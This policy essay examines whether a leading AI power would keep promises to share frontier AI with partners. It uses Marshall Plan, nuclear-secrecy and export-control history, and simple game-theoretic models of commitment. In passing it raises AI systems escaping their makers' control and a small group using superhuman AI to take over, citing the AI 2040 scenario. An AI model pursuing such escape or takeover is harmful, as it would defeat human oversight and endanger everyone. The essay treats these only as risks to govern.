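AI might cause harm severe enough to frighten everyone, whether through an accident, misuse by criminals, or a system that escapes its makers' control. The leader and its partners would then share a danger even without a common enemy. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew reported that across 25 countries a median of 34% of people were already more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, while 16% were more excited than concerned.

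However, unease about AI has not made people trust the leading powers to regulate it. In the same study, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, the two countries that build the most capable systems.

Governments have been less worried about catastrophe than about access to AI. The Stanford memo, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, found that large cross-border risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and rogue AI agents had not been central to debates on AI sovereignty. Officials in many middle powers and emerging economies saw these risks as remote. The AI risks that people in developing countries most easily recognise are that informal workers will lose their jobs and that labour will be worth less to global industry.

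The suspension of Fable 5 was a small test of whether partners share the leader's fears, and it caused more alarm abroad about Washington than about the model. Even governments that take the danger seriously may treat it as a reason to get the models sooner. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued in comments reported by Stanciuc that if allies moved first, they could use every capability their adversaries had.

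This could change quickly, as European opinion did after Prague. The Stanford researchers think that if powerful models spread widely and start causing failures in critical infrastructure, governments may make shared safety a much higher priority. The United States could then offer assured access to frontier AI in return for safety commitments. But the researchers doubt this bargain would be easy, because many countries do not consider Washington a reliable long-term partner.

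A common danger can lead even rivals to share. During the Cold War the Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine to the campaign against smallpox, and the United States supplied money and experts. Each country was safer if the disease disappeared everywhere, so each gained from helping people on the other side. But the vaccine did not give recipients power that a donor needed to fear. When the shared danger was nuclear war, the superpowers agreed to limit tests and the spread of weapons, but they did not try to build trust by giving each other reactors.

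AI resembles both cases, depending on what the leader shares. Fixes for software flaws, methods for testing dangerous models and warnings about attacks are like the vaccine. An attack on a poorly defended hospital network in Portugal can spread to one in Ohio, so Americans gain when the Portuguese network is secure. By Gowa's reasoning, this would hold even if Portugal were not an ally. The parameters of a frontier model are more like the reactor, because they strengthen whoever holds them, whatever the purpose. Fear of AI harm is therefore a good reason to share defences widely, including with China, but a weak reason to share AI's wealth or its most powerful systems.

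A shared danger also unites partners less when one of them seems to be its source. In 1948 the danger was the Red Army, which was plainly on the other side. The next serious AI accident could come from an American laboratory, a Chinese open-weight model or a criminal using either country's models, and governments might disagree for months about which it was. If an American system had caused it, some partners would ask Washington for help, and others would want to depend less on the United States.

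## How large could the power gap become, and would the leader's promises hold?

In 1948 Western Europe accepted help from the United States, which was far stronger than any Western European country and broadly kept its word. An AI leader might have an even larger advantage over its partners, who would then have to judge whether it would keep sharing once it needed nothing from them.

### The American lead after the war

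In February 1948 George Kennan, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, wrote in its *Review of Current Trends U.S. Foreign Policy* that the United States had about 50% of the world's wealth and 6.3% of its population. He gave no source for the wealth figure, and wealth is hard to measure when much of it is in ruins.

Output is easier to measure, though estimates vary a lot. lovemoney's *The world’s biggest economies the decade you were born* puts the American share of world output at 23.8% in 1960, "down 4.5%" from 1950. If that means percentage points, the 1950 share was about 28%. Starrs, in *American Economic Power Hasn’t Declined—It Globalized!*, gives 40% for 1960. The two probably convert foreign incomes into dollars differently. Services such as haircuts cost less in poor countries, so market exchange rates understate those countries' output and make the American share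 look bigger.

According to United Nations figures reported in Time, the United States and Canada made 39% of industrial output outside the communist countries in 1938 and 47% about 25 years later, mainly because Western Europe had been so weak just after the war. Western Europe had regained some of its share by then, so the North American share around 1950 was probably above 47%.

| Measure | Date | Share |
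| --- | --- | --- |
| World wealth | 1948 | United States, about 50% |
| World output | 1950 | United States, about 28% |
| World output | 1960 | United States, 24% or 40% |
| Industrial output outside communist countries | 1938 | United States and Canada, 39% |
| Industrial output outside communist countries | About 1963 | United States and Canada, 47% |
| Atomic bombs | Until August 1949 | United States, all of them |

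The United States gained less than one might expect from its atomic monopoly (last row), which looks like the most extreme advantage in the table. In the four years before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, Communists took over Czechoslovakia and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. Atomic bombs are little use against strikes or elections, and Kennan wrote in the same 1948 paper that Washington lacked the weapons to counter communist pressure on Greece and Italy directly.

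### Why Washington still needed Europe

Even with that lead, American planners did not think their country could be safe alone. *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry 2001) traces this concern to the 1930s, when Germany, Japan and Britain were each building closed trading blocs. By the time the United States entered the war, most strategists had decided that it could not remain a great industrial power if it could trade only with the Western Hemisphere. It needed markets and raw materials in Europe and Asia, and it needed to keep any hostile empire from controlling them.

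After the war, officials worried less about an invasion of Western Europe than about its poverty. Ikenberry quotes a 1947 CIA review that called economic collapse in the region, and the Communist governments that might follow, the greatest danger to American security. Later that year, the Policy Planning Staff's *Résumé of World Situation* reported that the communist advance in Western Europe had at least temporarily stopped, and listed the prospect of American aid among the important reasons.

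Kennan was unusually frank about how much this need mattered. After giving the 50% figure, he wrote that America's task was to keep "this position of disparity" without harming its own security, and that it could not allow itself "the luxury of altruism and world-benefaction". Both remarks were about Asia, where he thought the United States should stop talking about human rights and living standards and concentrate on Japan and the Philippines. Ikenberry quotes the first as if it described American plans for the whole postwar order. In the same document, Kennan urged Washington to support the recovery programme and a Western European union.

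The United States was equally rich in both cases, but Kennan favoured generosity where he thought America needed the recipients and advised against it where he thought it didn't. He was only one official, and others had more generous motives. Still, his paper gives some reason to doubt that a leader will share simply because it has plenty.

The Europeans feared being abandoned by the United States more than being ruled by it. According to a British diplomat quoted by Ikenberry, when Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin heard of Marshall's speech, he thought first that the Americans would not go home as they had after the First World War, and only then of the money.

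### The AI lead as it stands

The United States is less dominant in output than it was, with its share falling below a quarter, according to Starrs. It is further ahead in AI infrastructure, with around 75% of the world's AI compute on its soil compared with China's 15%, according to Song and colleagues.

The lead in models is much smaller, or at least sounds smaller because of how people measure it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay from July 2026, puts the best American models perhaps eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It also lists things that China makes more of or makes better, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots, drones, power plants and most metals. These matter because a factory that an AI system can design in an afternoon still needs steel and electricity.

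Nobody has a good way to convert an eight-month lead into a share of power. Eight months is an estimate of how long China would take to match today's American models, and it doesn't measure what the United States could do in the meantime. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists how to measure the American lead as an open research question. It also treats turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage over other countries as a separate and difficult task. That seems right, since even the American atomic monopoly did not keep Communists from taking power in Prague in 1948.

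### What some forecasters expect

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else with little loss to itself. No country has one today. Justen raised the possibility in 2024, imagining a leader whose AI had given it new weapons of mass destruction, enormous wealth, and protection against nuclear attack.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, suggests that such an advantage might not require a long lead. *AI 2040* says that AI companies will probably build systems smarter than humans within one to ten years, and that the first to do so is unlikely to be far ahead. But it warns that a small group might control the world's only such systems for some months, which could give the group several ways to take over. An eight-month lead is alarming if months are enough, though the follower has time to copy and respond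 if AI improves more gradually.

Faster economic growth could produce the same result more slowly. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, gives the example of an American economy growing at 150% a year while China's grows at 100%. America's output would multiply by 2.5 each year and China's by 2, so the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by 25% a year. After ten years, it would be about 9.3 times as large as at the start. At ordinary growth rates, a gap of one percentage point changes the ratio only slightly each year.

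| Years | Leader at 3%, rival at 2% | Leader at 150%, rival at 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.01 times the rival | 1.25 times |
| 5 | 1.05 times | 3.1 times |
| 10 | 1.10 times | 9.3 times |

Both columns start with two economies of equal size. A country that began with a quarter of world output and grew 150% a year, while everyone else grew 100%, would have half of world output after five years and three-quarters after ten, which is far beyond anything in the records of the 1940s.

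The arithmetic is sound, but the growth rates are a guess. They require AI that can run mines, chip factories and robot factories with hardly any human labour. In the discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a defender of the scenario attributes most of the dispute to this point and concedes that the scenario's policies make sense only if AI becomes much smarter than people and can cause explosive growth. The example also assumes that the difference in growth lasts ten years. This is another guess, because followers can buy, copy or steal the leader's inventions, and China already makes many of the machines such a boom would need.

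A partner that sees a reasonable chance of the leader outgrowing everyone, even without being convinced of it, has to consider whether the leader would keep its promises afterwards.

### How a strong state makes itself trusted

The most hopeful answer from history is that a strong state can earn trust by letting others limit what it does. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied the settlements after the great wars and argued that the winner always has three choices: dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to build an order they will support willingly. To build such an order, it has to persuade them that it won't dominate or abandon them.

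The strong state persuades weaker states by joining alliances and organisations whose rules take away some of its freedom. In return, the weaker states accept arrangements that suit it and will still bind them when it is weaker. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, under which the loser of an election accepts the result because the winner cannot use one victory to abolish the next election. International institutions can offer some of the same protection by limiting what a state gains from being ahead at a particular moment. Roland (2003), reviewing the book, highlights Ikenberry's claim that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions".

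Between 1944 and 1951 the United States helped set up the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. These arrangements survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, although many scholars expected them to fall apart when it happened. By then the United States led its nearest rival by a wider margin than any leading state had in three centuries, according to Ikenberry, and hardly any states tried to form a coalition against it.

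Ikenberry even expects wide power gaps to help states agree on rules. A very strong state can give up gains now in return for a lasting order, and the weak states facing it have more reason to want rules. If he is right, an AI leader with an enormous lead should find it easier to strike a bargain with its partners, and the worry about broken promises is overdone.

There are reasons to doubt this. Ikenberry concedes that Washington tried to tie other states down while leaving itself as free as possible. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises the book but doubts that "binding institutions" have the effects Ikenberry claims. Ikenberry also reports that the political scientist William Wohlforth had another explanation for the calm of the 1990s, which was that American power was so great that resistance would have been useless. An outside observer cannot tell whether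 states stay with a leader because they trust it or because they have no alternative.

The argument also fits best when the leader expects its lead to fade. Ikenberry calls the winner's power a "windfall", and it makes sense for a leader to use temporary power to set up rules that will protect it later. Kennan described America's controls in East Asia as "temporary ones which cannot long endure". A leader that expected its AI lead to widen every year would have less need for that protection, and would find the limits more irritating the longer they lasted.

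### When keeping a promise pays

Simple algebra shows what this kind of trust depends on. Let c be what sharing costs the leader each year, and b what its partners' cooperation is worth to it each year. That cooperation might be chips, export controls, military bases or restraint in building AI. Let δ (delta) be the weight the leader puts on next year relative to this one. The leader cares a bit less about next year, so if δ is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents to it today.

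Each year the partners cooperate first and trust the leader to share afterwards. If it ever fails to, they withdraw for good.

A leader that always shares gets b − c every year. Adding up all the years with their weights (1, then δ, then δ squared, and so on) gives a total of (b − c) / (1 − δ). A leader that breaks its promise gets b this year without paying c, and nothing after that. So keeping the promise pays when

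(b − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to

c ≤ δb

The leader shares each year to secure cooperation the next year, and keeps sharing as long as that cooperation is worth what it gives up. The table uses δ = 0.9 and c = 1.

| Value of cooperation (b) | Leader always shares | Leader breaks its promise now | Leader does better by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
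| 3 | 20 | 3 | Sharing |
| 1.05 | 0.5 | 1.05 | Breaking its promise |
| 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 | Breaking its promise |

At b = 3 the promise holds, because the leader gives up 1 for something worth 2.7. At b = 0.5 it fails, because what the leader gets in return is worth only 0.45. In the middle row, cooperation is worth more than the leader gives up, so the leader would prefer a lasting bargain to none, but it would still gain by cheating. With these numbers, the promise holds only if b is at least 1.11.

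The United States in 1948 was near the top of this table. It wanted customers, allies, bases, and governments that would keep Communists out. An AI leader might start there too, since it would need Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. But if its AI systems learned to do most of what partners now do for it, b would fall.

The assumption that partners withdraw for good overstates the leader's credibility. The EU signed up to Pax Silica while Washington's order still barred Europeans from Fable 5. That order probably wasn't a broken promise in the sense used here, but the signature doesn't suggest that Europe is about to withdraw permanently. If partners withdrew for only one year after a breach and then came back, the condition would become c ≤ δ(b − c), and the minimum b would rise from 1.11 to 2.11. Partners who depend on hosted access would find it even harder to leave.

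### If everyone can see the end coming

An expected fall in b damages cooperation before b falls. Suppose that cooperation is worth 3 a year now, and everyone knows that it will be worth only 0.5 from year 11. Working backwards from year 11 shows that cooperation would break down before the first ten years are over.

1. From year 11 the leader won't share, because sharing costs more than it brings. The partners know this, so they don't cooperate in year 11.

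2. In year 10 cooperation is still worth 3. But the leader knows that its partners will leave next year whatever it does. Sharing would cost 1 and buy nothing, so it doesn't share.

3. The partners can work this out too, so they don't cooperate in year 10 either. That leaves the leader with no reason to share in year 9.

4. The same reasoning applies to year 8 and every year before it, back to the present.

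The bargain never starts, even though it would have been worth 2 a year to the leader for a decade.

Governments don't reason quite like this, and the result depends heavily on everyone knowing the date when the partners will stop being useful. Suppose instead that each year brings some chance p that this will happen the year after, without anyone knowing when. The leader then values next year's cooperation at δ(1 − p)b, and the promise holds when c is no more than that. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, it holds for any p up to 63%. So a bargain can survive a large risk of collapse every year, as long as no one knows a date by which the collapse must come. If they do, the same problem returns, because in the final year before that date the leader has no future cooperation to gain by keeping its promise.

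This makes confident forecasts themselves slightly dangerous, because a leader that announced it would reach a decisive advantage by 2035 would give its partners a deadline to plan around.

The Marshall Plan also had an announced end date, but it didn't collapse early, because American officials expected to want a friendly Western Europe long after the aid ended. That gave them good reason to keep their word until the last shipment, and the Europeans could see that it did.

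### Justen's doubts

Justen saw the problem without the algebra, and suggested several ways for the United States to make its promises believable:

- build up a record of keeping smaller promises first
- let an international body, or the other parties, inspect what each side is doing
- proceed in small steps that either side can reverse
- put the commitment in a treaty
- agree the penalties for a breach in advance, perhaps with valuable assets held by a neutral third party

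The last idea is the easiest to add to the example. Once b has fallen to 0.5, sharing forever is worth −5 to the leader and breaking its promise is worth 0.5. If the leader had deposited something worth 5.5 with a third party and would lose it by breaking the promise, the two choices would be worth the same. The leader would have a reason to keep sharing after its partners had stopped being useful. The partners would know this today, so the backwards reasoning would never begin.

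The leader should want such a deposit too. In present value, it would gain about 13.0 from the ten good years and lose about 1.7 afterwards, leaving it 11.3 better off than without a bargain. A state that can bind itself can make deals it otherwise couldn't, which is a version of Ikenberry's point.

But somebody has to be able to keep the deposit from the leader, and Justen thinks all the usual methods may fail at this point. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any promise without consequences, because it could ignore sanctions and treaties and perhaps take the deposit back. Other states might expect this and refuse any deal, including deals that everyone would have liked. Justen calls the problem formidable and does not try to solve it.

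States that cannot trust the leader's promise may not only refuse it but also attack the leader. Justen mentions that China might attack American data centres to stop the United States from getting that far ahead. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a scenario where the US government races for control of AI.

Washington's recent record is also mixed on the first item in Justen's list, a reputation for keeping promises. Its refusal to guarantee the EU future access broke no promise, but it did little to build that reputation.

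### Being rich enough to be generous

One reply is that a leader with a huge lead would also be so rich that it would hardly notice the cost of sharing, which makes c small in the model. If AI makes the leader ten times richer and each dollar matters a tenth as much to it, the same gift has a c of 0.1, and the leader keeps giving even when b is only 0.5. The backwards reasoning also never starts, because the leader would still be willing to share in year 11. Sharing can therefore survive a wide power gap if its cost to the leader falls faster than the leader's need for partners.

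This assumes that the gift stays the same size. If the leader had promised a fixed share of its income, the gift would grow tenfold along with its wealth, and c would return to 1. Partners might therefore do better to ask for a fixed sum, which a rich leader is more likely to keep paying. But if the leader becomes ten times richer, a fixed sum leaves them further behind than before.

Greater wealth also does little to make a leader share power. A leader could easily pay for a foreign hospital and still be as unwilling as ever to hand over the parameters of its best model, because doing so would give up control.

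A leader might also share because it wants to. If it values the act of giving at, say, 0.6 a year, a gift with a c of 1 has a net cost of only 0.4, and the promise holds at b = 0.5. Alexander describes something close to this in *Introducing Plan A*. Other countries would accept the rules agreed by the United States and China, and would receive data centres, AI access and a share of future AI wealth. Alexander writes that including them "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI, but is "a nice gesture". A decent superpower may well behave this way, though Kennan called altruism a luxury even when the United States had half the world's wealth. Relying on goodwill also assumes that each later government and its voters will stay decent when nobody abroad can make them regret changing their minds.

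### Giving before the gap opens

Partners would rely less on the leader's promises if it gave them lasting assets early. A machine tool delivered to Turin in 1949 remained useful whatever Congress did next. An AI leader could likewise transfer chips, open-weight models, cash or company shares while it still wanted something from its partners. Justen notes that benefits that are easier to revoke require more credibility, and that money is hard to take back while access to a model can end at any time.

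Early transfers raise two difficulties. First, they reverse the commitment problem. If China were paid in advance to stop a dangerous AI project, the United States would have to trust China not to restart it. Justen's small steps help here, because each side does a little and then checks on the other. Second, Justen wants the early steps to be reversible so that neither side risks much, but a partner that fears a decisive advantage wants them to be irreversible before the gap opens. Any real agreement would have to switch from reversible to irreversible steps at some point, and the leader would have a strong incentive to delay the switch.

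An irrevocable gift may also lose its value. Chips age, and a model with no successor falls behind. Shares hold their value only while the leader's courts protect foreign owners. A state that could impose its will on everyone could take back nearly anything, so early gifts protect a recipient much better against a leader that simply changes its mind than against one that gains a decisive strategic advantage.

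### Plan A and preventing the gap

The most ambitious response is to stop anyone from getting so far ahead. *AI 2040*, by AI Futures Project, calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast of what governments will do.

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race for superintelligence, and they delay it until 2040. They make all AI research public, so dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Neither government has to trust the other. According to Alexander, they take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. By the scenario's estimate, they could find 98.5% of those existing chips. They then move the chips to data centres that the other side can inspect. Both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same pace.

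If either side breaks the deal, each can destroy the other's AI computers, an arrangement known in the scenario as mutually assured compute destruction. The plan also restricts the fastest-growing AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor, so that no country can quietly become nine times bigger than its rival.

Plan A changes the commitment problem by keeping b high. Neither country ever becomes able to ignore the other's reaction, so both have reason to keep their promises. The plan also protects against some cheating. Plan A estimates that a country that hid 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

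The scenario makes the large assumption that American leaders choose wisely, which includes giving up a lead and publishing research that their companies would rather keep secret. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares the scenario's preferred option, total research transparency, with three others and accepts that it would leave algorithmic secrets unprotected. China also has to want the deal. The essay *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that a confident and rising country would accept such intrusive inspection because it was eight months behind. A reply from one of the scenario's authors grants that the case for China's agreement would be much weaker if China caught up. It adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind usually does.

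The agreement would also have to last. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, notes that AI could eventually help enforce the agreement but would still be weak at this when the deal had to begin.

The essay's strongest objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes a discovery that alarms American regulators, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Dangerous practices end when most nations object to them, "weighted by bargaining clout". The scenario's author replied that this loose arrangement would still be much better than the present, and invited critics to propose something better. That may be true, but it is a weak institution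 by Ikenberry's standard, because a country's influence would still depend almost entirely on its power.

That is a particular problem for everyone except the two largest powers. Plan A keeps the United States and China dangerous to each other, which gives each a reason to keep its promises to the other, but neither has that reason to keep its promises to Kenya or Portugal. Alexander describes other governments as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers. One commenter on the essay predicted that whoever held the real power would negotiate among themselves to cut everyone else out.

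Middle-sized countries could try to narrow the gap themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that such countries, which it calls bridge powers, pool their computing infrastructure, specialised data and research. They would bet on promising areas where scale matters less, rather than try to match the largest companies' spending, and sell AI reliable enough for high-value industries that care about control over their tools. The plan assumes that such areas exist at the frontier and that these governments will pay for the work together, and so far the EU and Canada have only begun to discuss funding. But it does not depend on anyone's goodwill, and even partial success would give the leader something to lose by breaking its promises.

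## What changes because AI can also be used to do harm?

A leader in AI could keep every promise it made and still refuse to share its best technology, for fear of what others might do with it. In 1946 the United States refused to share its nuclear technology with Britain, its closest ally, which had helped it build the atomic bomb and would soon become the largest recipient of Marshall aid. Marshall goods also carried restrictions, mostly to keep useful goods from reaching the Soviets. Advanced AI resembles the technology Washington withheld in those years more closely than the wheat it gave away.

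### The ally that lost access

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in working out how to build an atomic bomb, and President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. The British hesitated, and within about a year the American project had overtaken theirs and the Americans stopped sharing most of what they learned. Churchill won back some access through the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, which promised a free exchange of information but also let the American president limit Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war.

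The agreement was secret, and Congress did not know of it when it passed the McMahon Act, formally the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act, which made no exception for Britain, forbade the new Atomic Energy Commission to supply any foreign government with fissionable material, the fuel for reactors and bombs. It even ruled out exchanges of information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data to help another country risked twenty years in prison.

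Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951) had already loosened the ban a little by allowing the communication of certain restricted data to other nations. Close cooperation on weapons returned only in 1958, after Britain had tested a working hydrogen bomb design and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik. The ban probably delayed Britain by years and cost it a good deal of money, but it did not stop Britain from getting the weapon, and it pushed the country to build its own capacity. If an AI leader cut off other countries today, few of them would have the scientists or the money to respond like that.

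The Act was less strict about radioisotopes, radioactive reactor by-products that doctors and researchers use. Its ban on supplying foreign governments did not cover them, and the United States began exporting them in 1947. It could therefore share some of the medical benefits of nuclear technology without sharing the bomb.

### Where Marshall goods might end up

The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 472* included a security rule for Marshall aid, section 117(d) of the Economic Cooperation Act. Under this rule, the head of the ECA had to refuse, "insofar as practicable", to supply recipients with goods for making a product that would go to a European country outside the plan, if the United States would refuse on security grounds to license that product for export there.

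Suppose an Italian firm wanted American steel to make ball bearings for Poland. If Washington would have refused a licence to ship the bearings there, the ECA was supposed to refuse Italy the steel. The firm could still have received steel for bearings it sold in Milan.

The United States had begun to control its own exports to the Soviet bloc at about the same time. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Export Controls to Eastern Europe*, a 1948 memorandum, explains that since 1 March every shipment there had needed an individual licence. The department lacked the staff and budget to stop other countries from re-exporting American goods, so it suggested using the Marshall agreements to do it. It also admitted that the government had no definite control over unclassified technical data, or over technicians who went to work in Eastern Europe.

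The Europeans cooperated, though not on everything. Siegbert (1949), the deputy chief of the ECA mission in London, reported by telegram that Britain's draft control list covered 101 of the 161 items on the main American one. Britain did not want to act alone and lose Eastern trade to its neighbours, so it had met six other governments in Paris that January, without the Americans.

Most of the delegates hoped to handle the matter quietly, so that the Soviet bloc would not see it as economic warfare. This was optimistic, because the Poles knew about the list and had come close to asking the British for a copy. The Italian delegate spoke almost inaudibly, and only about Italy's new trade agreement with the Soviet Union.

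In Parliament that March, Harold Wilson, the minister for trade, gave little more detail. He said Britain had discussed section 117(d) with the Americans on "numerous occasions" over nine or ten months, but he did not list the goods concerned (Hansard, 1949).

From 1950 the allies coordinated their export control lists through CoCom, which the U.S. State Department's *List of Abbreviations and Symbols* describes as a Paris-based coordinating committee of nations that worked to control exports of strategic goods to Communist countries. Congress wanted a tougher approach, but in a statement published by the Truman Library (1951), President Truman objected to a measure that he said used coercion to seek what only cooperation could achieve. He argued that no nation could "force its own system of controls upon every other nation". Later that year Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened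 to end American aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc.

The officials who ran the Battle Act had to decide which goods were strategic. Their May 1954 report to Congress, the Foreign Operations Administration's *East-West Trade Trends*, defined strategic goods as those that would contribute significantly to Soviet "warmaking power". It conceded that even bicycles and typewriters help an enemy's economy a little, and that two equally competent experts might disagree about an item. The allies bargained over much of what lay between clear cases such as cobalt, which was strategic, and butter, which wasn't.

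The United States and its allies did not always agree on export controls. The United States banned all its own exports to Communist China, yet West Germany's exports there rose from $2.8 million in 1952 to $25 million in 1953. A policy review that summer concluded that adding more items to the control lists brought diminishing returns. Washington decided to simplify the lists and put more effort into enforcing controls on the goods that mattered most.

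Marshall Plan goods always raised some dual-use concerns. But American officials worried about where the goods would go next, and hardly at all about what the French would do with a steel mill. Once NATO existed, they even wanted the French to make weapons.

Leaks were also less serious than they would be with AI. If 5% of a steel shipment reached Poland, the embargo still kept the other 95% out of the Soviet bloc, whereas a single leaked copy of a frontier model's parameters gives the recipient the whole model.

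### Atoms for Peace and the Indian bomb

Atoms for Peace is a better guide than the Marshall Plan to sharing something dangerous. Eisenhower proposed it to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, and in August 1954 a new Atomic Energy Act let the United States share civilian nuclear technology under agreements with individual countries. The United States helped dozens of countries acquire research reactors and trained foreign scientists at its Argonne laboratory.

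Recipients promised to use the help only for peaceful purposes. Under a typical early research reactor agreement, the United States leased the recipient a few kilograms of uranium, too weakly enriched for a bomb, and expected the used fuel back. A country that broke its promise could therefore lose its fuel supply, but it would keep the reactor and everything its scientists had learned.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, to promote civilian nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how its inspectors visit facilities and report to its board, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The agency can't punish anyone itself. It can also miss secret programmes, such as Iran's, which an Iranian opposition group exposed in 2002.

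India had shown the weakness of promises long before that. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. India promised both countries to use their help for peaceful purposes, but neither secured a right to international inspection. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. The Indian government maintained that it had kept its word because this was a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

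Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries tightened their rules and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Nobody could take back the reactor, which ran until 2010. American grain had given the United States leverage over India less than a decade earlier, but the reactor gave India a lasting capability that its suppliers could not control.

### Did civilian nuclear help spread the bomb?

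In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they also faced a military threat. He argues that civilian projects supply materials and train experts, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable to a government that later feels threatened.

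One objection is that a government already thinking about a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian help, so the ambition may cause the agreement. Statistically controlling for a country's wealth and security problems only partly addresses this. Other critics think the category of civilian help is too broad. Matthew Kroenig's research on nuclear assistance suggests that the real danger is sensitive help, such as equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. On that view, an agreement to train hospital physicists should cause little worry.

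In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but they also attract foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect. A country that runs its power stations on imported fuel and parts also has more to lose from sanctions.

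Fuhrmann and Miller counted different things. Many of Fuhrmann's agreements were for research and training, whereas Miller studied energy programmes, and India got its plutonium from a research reactor. Aid can also be dangerous even though it rarely leads to a bomb.

Suppose a country without civilian help has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a weapons programme, and that help triples this chance. Over thirty years, help raises the chance of starting one from 3% to 8.6%. More than nine in ten recipients would still not start one, but among fifty recipients we would expect about four programmes instead of one or two. That is a large increase if each programme might produce a bomb.

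If Miller is right that imported fuel restrains a country because the country can't do without it, then dependence is part of what makes the sharing safe. That is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to share AI and also leave recipients independent.

### Two dangers in sharing AI

Dennis and colleagues think the harm from some ways of sharing AI could outweigh the benefits. The first danger is misuse. A government might use advanced AI for intrusive surveillance, and governments or private groups might use it to develop weapons, including biological ones. Sharing AI gives more people the ability to do this. It also makes supervision harder, because the same security standards have to hold in many more places. The damage could cross borders and be worst in poorer countries, which have less to spend on prevention and response.

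People still disagree about how likely this is. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, cited an experiment by the research organisation RAND in which language models gave people planning a simulated biological attack little that they could not have found online. O'Keefe expected later models to be more useful to attackers, particularly by giving amateurs the practical troubleshooting help they lack. The experiment used models that are now long out of date, so it offers little reassurance about current ones.

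The second danger is competition. If sharing helps more developers reach the frontier, each may feel pressure to cut safety testing and release products before a less careful rival does. Governments can face the same pressure as companies. This is a problem for the lead-then-share strategy, which is meant to discourage racing, because sharing chips and training methods could help a state join the race.

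But most recipients are far from the frontier of AI development. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2027 a single training run could use $1 billion of compute, and a subsidised computing centre in Nairobi would not let Kenya compete at that scale. The competition argument is strongest against sharing with rich states that already want to compete at the frontier, such as the United Arab Emirates. The misuse argument applies to every recipient, because a small group could do serious damage with one copy of a dangerous model.

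### The price of being able to take it back

Model parameters, chips and know-how let a country use AI independently, but they are hard or impossible to take back. A supplier of hosted access can watch for abuse and stop it, but this control also makes recipients dependent, because the supplier can cut off a hospital as well as a criminal.

Whether the switch is worth having depends on how dangerous the model is and on what else people can get. Suppose a model is worth $100 million a year to a recipient. There is a 10% chance that somebody finds a seriously harmful use for it at the start of the year, which would cost the world $50 million a month. The supplier stops the abuse after one month if the model is hosted, but the abuse continues all year if anyone can download it. However, the hosted service has a 20% chance of being unavailable for the whole year for an unrelated political reason.

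The table gives expected costs in millions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Hosted: harm | Hosted: lost service | Hosted: total | Downloadable: harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous ($50 million a month) | 5 | 20 | 25 | 60 |
| Mild ($5 million a month) | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 | 6 |
| Dangerous, but an equal is already free to download | 60 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

Hosting is the better choice for the dangerous model but not for the mild one. In the last row, hosting prevents no harm because attackers use the other model, so the recipient risks losing its service without anyone being safer. If a rival released an equal model after eight months, hosting would still be better, at a cost of 45 compared with 60.

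This supports keeping the most dangerous models hosted as long as nobody else offers an equally capable one, and releasing the weights of the others. It also shows that a leader's restrictions become much less useful as open-weight models catch up. A large enough disaster would change this calculation. Even a very small chance of an engineered pandemic, for example, would outweigh any number of interrupted services.

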